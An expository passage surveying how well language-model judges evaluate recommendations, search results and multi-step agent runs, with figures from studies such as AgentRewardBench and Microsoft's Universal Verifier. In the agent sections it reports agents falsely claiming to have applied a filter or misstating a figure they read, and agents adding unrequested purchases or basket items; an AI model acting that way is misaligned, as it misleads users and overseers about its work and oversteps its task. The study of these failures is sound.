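Language-model judges commonly approve too much, as Spotify's did, and training on human labels can reduce the problem. The Chinese shopping platform Taobao uses one language model to infer shoppers' interests from their histories and a second to judge whether each inferred interest is sound. Measured against human annotators' labels, the judge had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.67 before training. Together with its accuracy of 68%, those figures imply that it passed about 88% of the interests that the annotators rejected. After training on the annotators' verdicts, its precision rose to 0.80, its recall fell to 0.86, and the implied share of rejected interests that it passed fell to about 39%.

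The annotators were not the shoppers, though, and nobody asked the shoppers about their interests. The annotators' rules accept tennis as an interest for someone who bought a racket, but reject yoga when the only evidence is a pair of yoga pants. The rules are sensible, but the racket may have been a present, and the owner of the yoga pants may do yoga every morning. Training a model on these verdicts teaches it to reason as the annotators do.

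A simpler method is to tell the judge to be strict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to reject items by default and approve one only if the user's history leaves no doubt. They tested whether the judge could rank a set of recommenders correctly. Recommendation data usually covers only items that a recommender showed or that users sought out, so they used two datasets that avoid this problem. In one, shoppers rated 16 coats picked at random. In the other, every user had left feedback on every video in a large set.

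On the coats, the judge's ranking of the recommenders had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking from users' own ratings, when both used nDCG on the first five items. The usual method, which checks recommendations against items held back from the user's history, had a correlation of −0.48 with the users' ranking. The evidence for instructing the judge to reject items by default was mixed. Removing that instruction cut the judge's correlation from 0.76 to 0.38, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.62 when the measure was the share of good items in the first five.

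The test also ranked fewer than ten recommenders and, as with agents A and B, a good ranking doesn't show that the judge is right about whether a particular shopper would like a particular coat. For the videos, the reference label was a record of behaviour, because Que and colleagues counted a video as liked if the user had watched it at least twice.

#### The same film with a different explanation

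A model's rating of a recommendation can change with the explanation that accompanies it, even when the recommendation stays the same. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 14 models read film recommendations with differently written explanations and rated, among other things, whether each film was a high-quality recommendation that fitted the user's taste. One model's average rating on this question ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 out of 5, depending only on how the explanation had been produced.

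The researchers also had 216 people rate some of the explanations. Grok, the model that agreed with them most, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.45. People were also open to persuasion, giving their highest average ratings to explanations by a language model that knew nothing about the user or the recommender and had invented the user's tastes. But these people were not first-party judges. Like the models, they were told to imagine that they had recently watched three films from someone else's history. Someone reading about their own supposed tastes might have noticed that they were invented.

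### Judges trained to predict engagement

Another way to deal with the missing request is to train the judge on what users do next. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, built such a judge at Netflix. It predicts whether a person will play something from a row of recommended titles or skip the row, based on up to 50 events from their viewing history and details such as the time and the device. When someone plays a title, the reference labels count its row as a play and the rows above it, which the person scrolled past, as skips.

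The designers have a good reason for using behaviour, because a judge that reasons from history alone can defend either verdict and needs something else to decide between them. They asked a capable model to write two arguments about the same person and row, one for a play and one for a skip. They then removed every pair in which either argument got a fact wrong, which left 960 of 1,246. In one pair, the case for a play rested on the viewer's recent taste for light-hearted films, and the case for a skip rested on a longer record of intense, emotional ones. Both arguments fit the history, and the viewer skipped the row.

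This result also weakens a common check on model judges, which is to ask people whether the judge's explanations are persuasive. Human evaluators found about 80% of the reject-by-default judge's explanations persuasive, but wrong answers can often be explained persuasively too.

Ziabari and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as their judge by giving it both arguments for each case and teaching it to prefer the one that matched what the person had done. Before training, the model predicted plays three times as often as skips on data with equal numbers of each. After training, it predicted them almost equally often. Its Macro-F1 score, which balances precision and recall across both outcomes, rose by 32% relative to the untrained model. It then matched the predictor Netflix already used, which depends on a large set of hand-built features.

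Another advantage of behavioural labels is that they come from the actual user, whereas annotators have to imagine her. The Alexa annotators' guesses matched users hardly more often than giving the same answer every time would have. Behavioural labels also cover people who never fill in a form. Predicting plays is a reasonable goal for a company that wants to forecast the result of a live experiment before running it, and Ziabari and colleagues describe their task as predicting engagement.

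#### Why a perfect predictor can fail an intent audit

The trouble starts if an auditor uses such a judge to check whether engagement reflects what users wanted. Suppose a service recommends 100 films, each to a different viewer, and later learns from the viewers which ones suited them:

| | Suited the viewer | Did not suit the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Played | 35 | 15 |
| Skipped | 10 | 40 |

A judge that predicts every play and skip correctly is 100% accurate against the behavioural labels but 75% accurate against what the viewers wanted, and it approves all 15 plays that disappointed them. More data and a stronger model won't help, because they only make the judge better at predicting plays and skips. A judge that knew exactly what every viewer wanted would score 75% against the behavioural labels, so its developers would conclude that it was the worse judge and drop it.

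The circularity is most harmful when the recommender learns from the same signal as the judge. If the recommender gets better at attracting plays that disappoint users, the 15 in the table grows, and the judge reports an improvement. These errors fall on exactly the cases that the audit is supposed to find, whereas random errors would add noise. A judge trained on Twitter's engagement records would rate Twitter's engagement-based ranking as successful, even though the ranking picked political tweets that users did not prefer.

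Users' behaviour matches their wishes more often on some services than on others. In the Alexa data, Ferreira and colleagues compared users' ratings with 39 features of their conversations, most of them behavioural. The strongest predictor was how far the user got through the task, and its correlation with the rating was only 0.26. A skip on Netflix doesn't always mean dislike either, because a viewer who already knows what she wants to watch will scroll past rows she would have enjoyed on another evening.

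An auditor can avoid this circularity by collecting some labels from another source, as Microsoft's Bing does with feedback from its searchers. The most useful cases are those where the user's report and her behaviour disagree. The table has 25 of them, and the perfect predictor of behaviour gets every one wrong. If such cases were rare, a judge's overall accuracy would hide these errors. An auditor should look for them, for instance by surveying people who started a film and soon stopped watching, and people who skipped one and later searched for it.

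### What users' own reports can settle

A user can settle which reading of her request was right and whether a recommendation was to her taste. If she says that she wanted the information for her sibling, or that the laptop's fans bother her, no annotator can overrule her. For many requests, it is better to ask her later. A laptop's buyer will know more about its noise after a week of use than when the agent recommends it, and a listener knows more about a podcast after hearing it than from its description.

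Most users don't report anything, and those who do may be unusual. Alexa users rated only 16.7% of the conversations that Ferreira and colleagues studied, even though the assistant asked them to, and the ratings clustered at 1 and 5. An average of such ratings mainly reflects people with strong feelings. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a random sample of users and following up with those who don't answer, but that takes far more work than reading a log.

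A satisfaction rating also reflects parts of the experience other than whether the user got what she asked for. Some searchers in the study by Chu and colleagues gave conversations lower ratings because the helper was slow or had an aggressive tone, neither of which shows that the answer was wrong. A narrower question, such as "Did this give you what you asked for?", should keep out more of these complaints. A user who is asked a month later may also judge a recommendation by what she wants now instead of what she wanted when she made the request.

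Users also can't report on what they never saw. The buyer knows whether her laptop is quiet enough for her, but she can't tell whether the shop had a quieter one for under $800 unless someone shows her the alternatives.

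## How well do model judges grade search results?

Users report on only a small share of the results a search engine returns, so search companies have long paid other people to grade them. In late 2022, Microsoft's Bing began using language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of the measurements it makes without live users. Researchers have since compared model judges with people on many public test collections. Search results are probably the easiest case for a model judge because it has to read only one request and one text.

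### From query to grade

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe a version of Bing's procedure that they tested on TREC documents. For each document, a program fills in a prompt and sends it to the model, which works through these steps:

1. It reads the grade definitions. The model should imagine writing a report on the topic. It gives a 2 if the page is mainly about the topic or contains vital information, a 1 if the report could use anything on the page, and a 0 otherwise.
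2. It reads the query and, if the searcher left any, notes on what she wanted.
3. It reads the text of the page.
4. It considers the likely intent behind the query, then scores how well the page matches that intent and how trustworthy the page is.
5. It weighs those two scores and gives a final grade, which is the only one that counts as the label.

One of the TREC queries is "hubble telescope achievements". Its author noted that she wants scientific achievements, and that pages only about the telescope's shortcomings and repairs don't count. A page about a repair mission on a reputable site might score 0 for intent, 2 for trustworthiness and 0 overall. A judge who hadn't seen her notes could easily give the same page a 1, since repairing a telescope in orbit is also an achievement.

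Thomas and colleagues tried 32 versions of this prompt with GPT-4 on 3,000 documents and compared the results with labels from the TREC assessors who had written the queries. With the two relevant grades merged, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for the intermediate scores on intent and trustworthiness raised kappa by 0.21 on average, and including the part of the query writer's notes about which documents should count raised it by 0.06. Asking the model to imagine five separate judges lowered it by 0.13.

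Small changes in wording mattered almost as much. The researchers paraphrased the best prompt 42 times without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some wordings worked better than others. A published kappa for a model judge therefore applies only to the exact prompt tested, and an auditor who rewrites the instructions has to test the judge again.

The best of the 32 prompts reached a kappa of 0.64, higher than the 0.52 that Thomas and colleagues calculated for two groups of trained assessors in an older study. That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because two-thirds of the 3,000 documents in the sample were relevant, compared with about 6% of the judged documents in the full collection. The published figures imply that the model labeled about 79% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others as relevant. At those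 rates, its kappa across the full collection would be about 0.40, and only about a third of its "relevant" labels would be right, compared with 94% in the sample.

### How Bing chose its judge

Bing's reference labels come from first-party judges, who rate results from their own searches. These employees, contractors and members of the public marked results as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time they searched. By the time of the study, their labels had produced about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. Bing's engineers used such labels to choose a language model and a prompt, checking how often the model gave the preferred result the higher score. They then used the chosen model and prompt to label results on a large scale.

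The model judge was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers when both were checked against the searchers' own labels. Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and its best-trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often the judge was wrong. The model cost about a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers.

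Still, this is better evidence than agreement with outside assessors. If the assessors' labels had been the reference, every disagreement would have counted as the model's error, and the model could never have scored higher than the assessors. The model did have an advantage, because engineers picked its prompt for agreement with searchers. But choosing a prompt this way seems to produce a real improvement. In the TREC experiment, when Thomas and colleagues picked the best paraphrase on half of the documents, it beat the original wording on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits.

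Bing's test cases also came with descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate on ordinary queries, which lack such descriptions. An auditor who has only a log of requests will therefore probably get worse results than Bing did.

### Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings

Search researchers also test whether a model's labels put systems in the same order as human labels do. They measure this with Kendall's tau, which compares the two orders pair by pair:

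τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in the same order and D is the number in the opposite order, ignoring ties. Voorhees's assessors reached about 0.9 with one another, so many researchers treat that value as the standard for model labels.

A model judge can rank search systems in the same order as people do while mislabeling many individual results, or label most results correctly and still get the ranking wrong. Suppose three search systems return 100 results each, and people find 60 of system A's results relevant, 50 of B's and 40 of C's. One model judge rejects 20% of the relevant results and accepts 40% of the irrelevant ones, whichever system they came from. It mislabels 90 of the 300 results, but it accepts 64 from A, 60 from B and 56 from C, which keeps the systems in the right order. Another judge labels everything from A and B correctly but accepts 25 of C's irrelevant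 results. It mislabels only those 25, but it accepts 65 of C's results in total and so ranks C first instead of last.

| | Human labels | Judge with evenly spread errors | Judge with errors only on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's relevant results | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| B's relevant results | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C's relevant results | 40 | 56 | 65 |
| Wrong labels out of 300 | | 90 | 25 |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.40 | 0.83 |
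| Kendall's tau | | 1 | −0.33 |

The judge with evenly spread errors gets 30% of its labels wrong and still ranks the systems correctly, although it shrinks A's lead over C from 20 results to 8. The other judge gets only 8% wrong but moves C, the worst system, into first place. Errors could be concentrated on C if, for example, it used the judge's own language model to choose its results and so shared the judge's mistakes.

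Published comparisons mostly look like the case with evenly spread errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model labels, submitted by eight teams for the same passages from the TREC 2023 Deep Learning track. Kappa with the human labels on four grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, while tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. The judge with the highest kappa had a lower tau than 24 of the other 41. A team from NIST reproduced Bing's prompt with a small model, Llama 3 8B. The model never gave the top grade, which people had given to 377 passages, but its labels still ranked the systems with a tau of 0.94.

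The judge with the highest kappa used UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method that Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues released in 2024. TREC 2024 also used UMBRELA in its retrieval-augmented generation track, in which systems search for documents and write an answer from them. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) cite a tau of 0.89 between rankings from UMBRELA's labels and from human labels, about the same as Voorhees found between rankings from different people's labels. On individual passages from earlier TREC collections, UMBRELA's kappa with human labels was only 0.3 to 0.4 using four relevance grades and 0.4 to 0.5 using two.

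An experiment by Arabzadeh and Clarke shows that the best way to judge single documents need not be the best way to rank search systems. They had GPT-4o judge the same documents in several ways, including UMBRELA's grades and direct comparisons of two documents. When people had given one document the highest grade for its query and rejected the other, direct comparison picked the right one 91% of the time and UMBRELA 79%, with tied grades counted as wrong. For ranking systems, however, UMBRELA agreed more closely with the human ranking, with a tau of 0.89 to 0.92 on three collections, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for direct comparison. Arabzadeh and Clarke point out that this test may favour graded labels, because the human ranking also came from grades.

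### Where good rankings stop being useful

Human and model labels produce much less similar rankings of queries than of systems. Thomas and colleagues ranked 250 TREC queries by how badly search systems served them, once with human labels and once with the model's. Tau between the two rankings was only 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 when they ranked 110 sets of search results. At a tau of 0.43, more than a quarter of query pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings. Thomas and colleagues suggest that many queries have similar scores, so small differences can easily reorder them. But an auditor who wants to know which requests an agent handles worst would depend on this weaker agreement.

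The measure used to score search systems also affects tau. In the Brazilian legal-search collection *NormasTCU*, three models, each with two prompts, graded documents for a comparison of 15 systems. Their weighted kappa with individual annotators was 0.32 to 0.53, while the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.55 to 0.73. Tau was 0.81 to 0.92 when the researchers scored systems by nDCG@10, 0.83 to 0.94 when they used the rank of the first relevant document, and 0.79 to 0.87 when they used the share of the first ten results that were relevant.

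Of these measures, the share of relevant results is closest to what an intent audit reports. The labels used to calculate that share can be poor even when the system rankings look good. GPT-5 mini gave at least partial credit to almost half of the 360 documents that every annotator had rejected, but its system rankings had a tau of 0.90 or more on the two measures that reward a good order of results. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of the same keyword search, so the results may not hold for a more varied set.

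### More detailed instructions and harder requests

Since separate scores for intent and trustworthiness helped Bing's judge, other researchers have split relevance into more parts. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) uses four prompts to grade how exactly a passage answers the query, whether it stays on the topic, how much of it concerns the query, and whether it gives useful context. A final prompt gives the model those grades along with the query and passage, and the model returns a label from 0 to 3. A person can see which criterion led to a low label.

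In the collection Rahmani and colleagues assembled, a judge using these four criteria had the second-highest tau, at 0.95, but a kappa of only 0.18. It gave half of all passages a 2, while people gave that grade to fewer than a fifth of them. The extra detail did not make the labels match people's here, though it may make labels easier to check.

In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) instead derive a rubric from labelled examples. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, explains the patterns in an equal number of examples of each grade. It then turns those explanations into rules about intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness, and another model applies the rules to new passages. On three TREC collections, kappa was 0.20 to 0.25 on four grades and reached 0.46 when the researchers merged the grades into two.

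The rubric did not consistently improve rankings either. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the rubric's tau on the 2019 collection was 0.92, slightly above UMBRELA's 0.89. On the passages that Rahmani and colleagues used, the rubric's tau fell to 0.56, while UMBRELA reached 0.93 with the same model. Adding a step in which the judge reasoned through the rubric raised its tau from 0.56 to 0.70. Dewan and colleagues had no direct mapping to those passages, so they had to match them by text, which may have added errors.

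Requests in the TREC 2025 retrieval-augmented generation track were harder, with several sentences instead of a few keywords. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 sets of model labels, and that the best sets had agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human assessors. The organisers describe even the best agreement as limited. These fractions aren't kappas, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier results. But long requests with several conditions are closer to what people ask of agents.

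Another TREC 2025 track evaluated systems that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that a model judge following the human assessors' instructions produced system rankings that correlated with the assessors' rankings at a tau of 0.68 on one task and 0.87 on the other. The judge agreed with the assessors on 86.7% of individual answers, but kappa was only 0.50 because some labels were much more common than others.

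### Right for the right reasons

A judge can label an article correctly without finding the relevant information in it. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested whether models found that information, using Wikipedia articles in which people had highlighted every passage relevant to a query. They first asked models whether each article was relevant. Llama 3.1 8B recognised at least 90% of the relevant articles, but it also accepted about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highest. GPT-4.1 mini was stricter, recognising 61% to 72% of the relevant articles and accepting 20% to 22% of the same irrelevant ones.

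The models then had to copy out the relevant parts of articles that people had judged relevant. People had highlighted 53% to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1 mini selected, depending on the examples in the prompt. The model found 67% to 84% of the human highlights. Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered through the article, and Llama also had trouble with short passages in long articles. On one of the two collections, Llama selected more than half of the article about 81% of the time, so it could easily include the right passage without having identified it.

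Two people would also highlight somewhat different text, so not every mismatch is a mistake. Both models are small, and stronger ones may do better. The method is still useful for an audit because it gives a human reviewer something specific to check. If a judge says that a laptop is quiet, the reviewer can check whether the sentence it selected is about the fan or the keyboard.

### Do human labels have to remain the reference?

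People who accept model labels for ranking systems can point to taus near 0.9, about what a second set of human labels would give. A single human assessor can also do worse than a model. In *NormasTCU*, when systems were ranked by nDCG@10, two annotators' labels each gave a tau of only 0.54 against the combined human labels, while every model judge reached at least 0.81. Those two annotators had each left more than a tenth of the documents unjudged, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still fair for an auditor who can afford only one busy expert.

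Other researchers hold that human labels must remain the reference. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) quote Ian Soboroff of NIST, who argues that letting a model write the reference labels means "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". If a search system finds a relevant document that the judge fails to recognise, the judge counts it as a mistake, so a system can lose points for being better than the judge. Human labels also impose a ceiling, which Parry and colleagues found when the best search systems scored close to a human ranking. But a person is less likely than a language model to share the blind spots of a search system built on a language model.

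Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued in 2024 that model labels still cannot replace human ones, based partly on a set of results built to get high grades from UMBRELA. In the 2025 paper, they and seven coauthors tested a more ordinary situation, in which developers use the judge to improve their search system. They took the results that systems had submitted to the TREC 2024 track and re-sorted them by UMBRELA's grades. The re-sorted results scored better against human labels, so the model's grades were useful inside a search system.

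UMBRELA then became a much worse measure of those systems. Its labels and human labels ranked the two systems differently in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share before re-sorting. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's labels, because the same grades had also been used to sort their results. With human labels, those twelve scored only 0.68 to 0.72. As with system C in the table above, the judge's errors favoured systems that shared its judgements.

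The sceptics also doubt that a judge that ranked past systems well will rank future ones well. Dietz and colleagues note that researchers test judges on systems from the years when the test collections were new, while future systems will probably rely more on language models. A judge can also get a high tau mostly by telling good systems from bad ones, but a company choosing between two strong systems needs the judge to rank those two correctly. Saha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems.

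A good result for one judge doesn't carry over to another, either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five model judges on 4,000 comparisons between answers from nine systems, which people had also voted on. This was not a search test, but it raises the same problem. The rank correlation (tau) between the judges' rankings and the human ranking was 0.89 for two judges, 0.67 for two others and 0.17 for the fifth. The median of 0.67 was below the 0.8 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Two low-cost models agreed with people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic, so price is a poor guide to choosing a judge.

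Every judge's tau in that study was also within the range that random errors would produce. With only nine systems, the researchers couldn't tell random mistakes from a consistent preference for particular systems. A test on a handful of agents would have the same weakness.

The evidence for model labels supports using them to compare versions of a system during development, when the differences are large and the system doesn't use the judge or a closely related model. Agreement on individual labels is too low to support using them to count or list failures. The sceptics' evidence supports keeping human labels for comparing systems that perform similarly and for evaluating systems that share a model with the judge, but it doesn't show that people must label everything. Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who worked on Bing's judge, also wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with eight others, and Bing's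 practice fits both positions. It uses model labels, but still treats searchers' own labels as the reference and has trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's output every week.

Many agents and model judges run on language models from the same few companies, so the sceptics' warning will often apply to intent audits. Before using a judge to compare two agents, an auditor should have people label a sample from each and check whether the judge makes the same kinds of errors at the same rate on both.

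## How well do model judges score multi-step agent actions?

An agent's run can fill dozens of screens, unlike a search result. Suppose the user who wants a quiet laptop under $800 asks an agent to buy one. The only evidence about fan noise may be a review on the twelfth screen, and the full price may appear only at checkout. The agent may find the right laptop but leave it in the basket without buying it. The shop may require a password that the agent doesn't have, so the user gets no laptop through no fault of the agent's. Or the agent may buy the right laptop but add a $90 warranty that she never wanted. A judge has to find the evidence in the run and then decide how much each problem matters.

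### Where judges stood in 2025

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to office software. Experts marked whether each run had succeeded, whether it risked side effects, and whether the agent had got stuck repeating the same actions. The researchers then compared 12 model judges with the experts.

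None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%. The best was GPT-4o, given the agent's steps and a text outline of the final page, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. About three in ten of the runs it passed were therefore failures. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge accepted the claim. Judges were much worse at spotting side effects. When a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, flagged one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

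The benchmarks' own checking programs made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers, because the answers came in an unexpected form. As a result, their recall was only 55.9%, though their precision was 83.8%. One program required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the name in a full sentence.

Both kinds of error changed which agent looked better. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the runs by an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL. The GPT-4o judge passed 50.0% and 52.6% respectively, and the checking programs passed 25.6% and 29.5%. The judge overrated the GPT-4o agent by 8 points and the Qwen agent by 19, which reversed their order.

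### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, replaces one large judgement with many small ones. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it makes 65 calls to a language model, most of them in parallel. It works through these steps:

1. It writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. In early versions, a single call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
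2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. It keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, five at most in this example, and notes what each one shows.
4. It removes criteria whose conditions never arose and checks the rubric's other assumptions against the screenshots.
5. It rescores the rubric using the screenshots, having first scored it from the agent's recorded actions alone. Where the agent's account and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots count. This comparison caught an agent that reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page it had read gave 2.8%.
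6. It looks for lasting effects that the user didn't request. One agent was supposed only to compare two shops' delivery times for a coolant sensor, but it also put the sensor in the basket.
7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, judging by her primary intent.
8. It classifies any failures and finds the steps where they happened.

The rubric gives the process score, and step 7 gives the outcome verdict. The process score is

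r = Σ points earned / Σ points available

where both sums cover only the criteria that apply. For example, one user asked what a window seat would cost on a direct flight. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues require for a pass. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have applied, and the score would have been 9/9.

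The choice of criteria can decide whether a run passes. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an earlier rubric gave points for ticket prices and links that the user hadn't requested. The agent got 5 of 9 points under that rubric and 5 of 6 under the corrected one, so the same run went from a fail to a pass.

The verifier also avoids penalising one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was still a failure, because the user got the wrong person's figure.

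When process and outcome are scored separately, an agent that can't get past the laptop shop's password request but reports the problem succeeds on process and fails on outcome. An intent audit needs the outcome score, because the user has no laptop whether or not the agent reports the problem. The process score helps engineers decide whether to fix the agent or get it a password.

### How often the verifier is wrong

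Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two earlier judges. The one from the benchmark WebVoyager gives a model all the screenshots and the agent's final answer at once. WebJudge lists the task's key points, selects the most relevant screenshots, and judges from those and the agent's actions. The comparison used 140 runs that Microsoft's own annotators had labelled and the 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. These are the error rates for outcome verdicts:

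| Judge | Model | In-house: false positive rate | In-house: false negative rate | In-house: kappa | Outside: false positive rate | Outside: false negative rate | Outside: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
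| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets. Other figures in the paper imply that the in-house set had 81 successes and 59 failures, a success rate of 58%. The verifier's verdicts would put the rate at about 40%. Those of WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would put it at about 63%, which is closer because the judge's wrong passes and wrong rejections partly cancel out. Its verdicts on individual runs would be much less useful, though, since about 27 of the 88 runs it passed would be failures.

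Both comparisons are biased towards the Universal Verifier. The in-house annotators followed the same guidelines that the verifier applies, and its designer spent three weeks improving it against their labels. The outside annotators gave the labels in the table after reading the verifier's reasoning. The verifier had a false negative rate of 0.62 against the verdicts they gave before reading it, which means it rejected 62% of the runs they had judged successful. Some of those rejections were probably right, but the verifier may well reject more than a third of successful runs.

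### A simple judge on phone tasks

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges need such elaborate designs. Their dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents on Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models, all released in 2025, to make 30 judges.

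Five of the six methods came from earlier benchmarks, including one that shows the model only the final screen and another that first divides the task into subgoals. The researchers designed the sixth, a simple method that gives the model the agent's actions in order, with up to 48 screenshots, and asks for a verdict. With Gemini 3 Flash, this method was 90.9% accurate, the highest of all 30 judges. It was also the best method with two of the other four models and came within 1.2 percentage points of the best with the other two. The final-screen method with GPT-5-mini had the lowest accuracy, 76.4%.

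The students' 88.4% is their rate of agreement with one another, not their accuracy, so the judge's 90.9% accuracy doesn't mean it beat them. If each student made mistakes independently and equally often, that agreement rate would mean each was right about 94% of the time.

Most of the difference between the phone judge's precision of 87.6% and the 69.8% that GPT-4o reached in AgentRewardBench comes from how often the agents succeeded. About 53% of the phone runs were successes, compared with 27% of the web runs. The published figures imply that the two judges passed similar shares of failed runs, about 15% for the phone judge and 14% for GPT-4o. If only 27% of the phone runs had been successes, the phone judge's precision would also have been about 70%. The phone judge recognised more of the real successes, 96% compared with 83%, though phone tasks may be easier to judge.

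Judges made opposite mistakes on the same runs depending on which model they used. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing judging methods got wrong. When the methods used GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges had rejected, most often because they relied on the last screen and missed earlier actions. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, and 71 were failures that the judges had passed. In many of those, the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park. Replacing the model inside a judge can therefore change an audit from underreporting success to overreporting it.

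#### Rankings and training rewards

Wang and colleagues also checked which measures of a judge's quality predict how well it ranks agents. They treated each agent on each of six source benchmarks as a separate case, which gave them 24 success rates to rank. F1, which combines precision and recall, was the best predictor across the 30 judges, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.89 for accuracy and 0.00 for precision.

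Precision predicts so little because a judge can raise it by rejecting every doubtful run. One judge had a precision of 92% but rejected 36% of successful runs, and its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 16 percentage points on average. The most accurate judge's estimates were off by about 6 points. The ranking test was fairly easy because the true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%. Some of that spread came from differences in benchmark difficulty rather than agent quality.

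A judge's errors can also affect what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and gets a reward for each run that counts as a success. Wang and colleagues trained the same small phone agent with four sources of reward, then tested all four versions with the benchmark's own checking program:

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Agent's success on easy tasks | Agent's success on all tasks |
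|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Simple judge, GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| Simple judge, GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Simple judge, Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The agent did better when its rewards were more accurate, although the checking program had an advantage because it supplied both the reward and the final test. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision (94% compared with 80%) and produced a slightly better agent. That would make sense if rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. But these results come from the best point in each training run, and by the end the two agents tied at 25.9% across all tasks. The reported computing time also suggests only one training run per reward source, so chance could explain a gap of two or three points.

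### Does the design matter more than the model?

Rosset and colleagues argue that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. When they ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, false positives fell but false negatives rose, and neither judge's kappa came close to the verifier's. Wang and colleagues conclude that, among good methods, the choice of model matters more than the choice of method. Across all 30 of their judges, the method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the model explained 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the method explained 11% and the model 49%. They excluded those two methods after seeing the results, so the drop to 11% mainly shows that the remaining methods performed similarly.

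Rosset and colleagues' own tests suggest that the verifier's design and its underlying model both matter, and by about the same amount. On the in-house set, the verifier had a kappa of 0.53 when it ran entirely on GPT-4o and 0.68 when it ran entirely on GPT-5.2. When both used GPT-4o, the verifier's kappa was 0.22 higher than that of WebVoyager's judge. When both used o4-mini, it was 0.15 higher than WebJudge's. The verifier's low false positive rate depends heavily on the model, because with GPT-4o it marked 36% of failures as successes.

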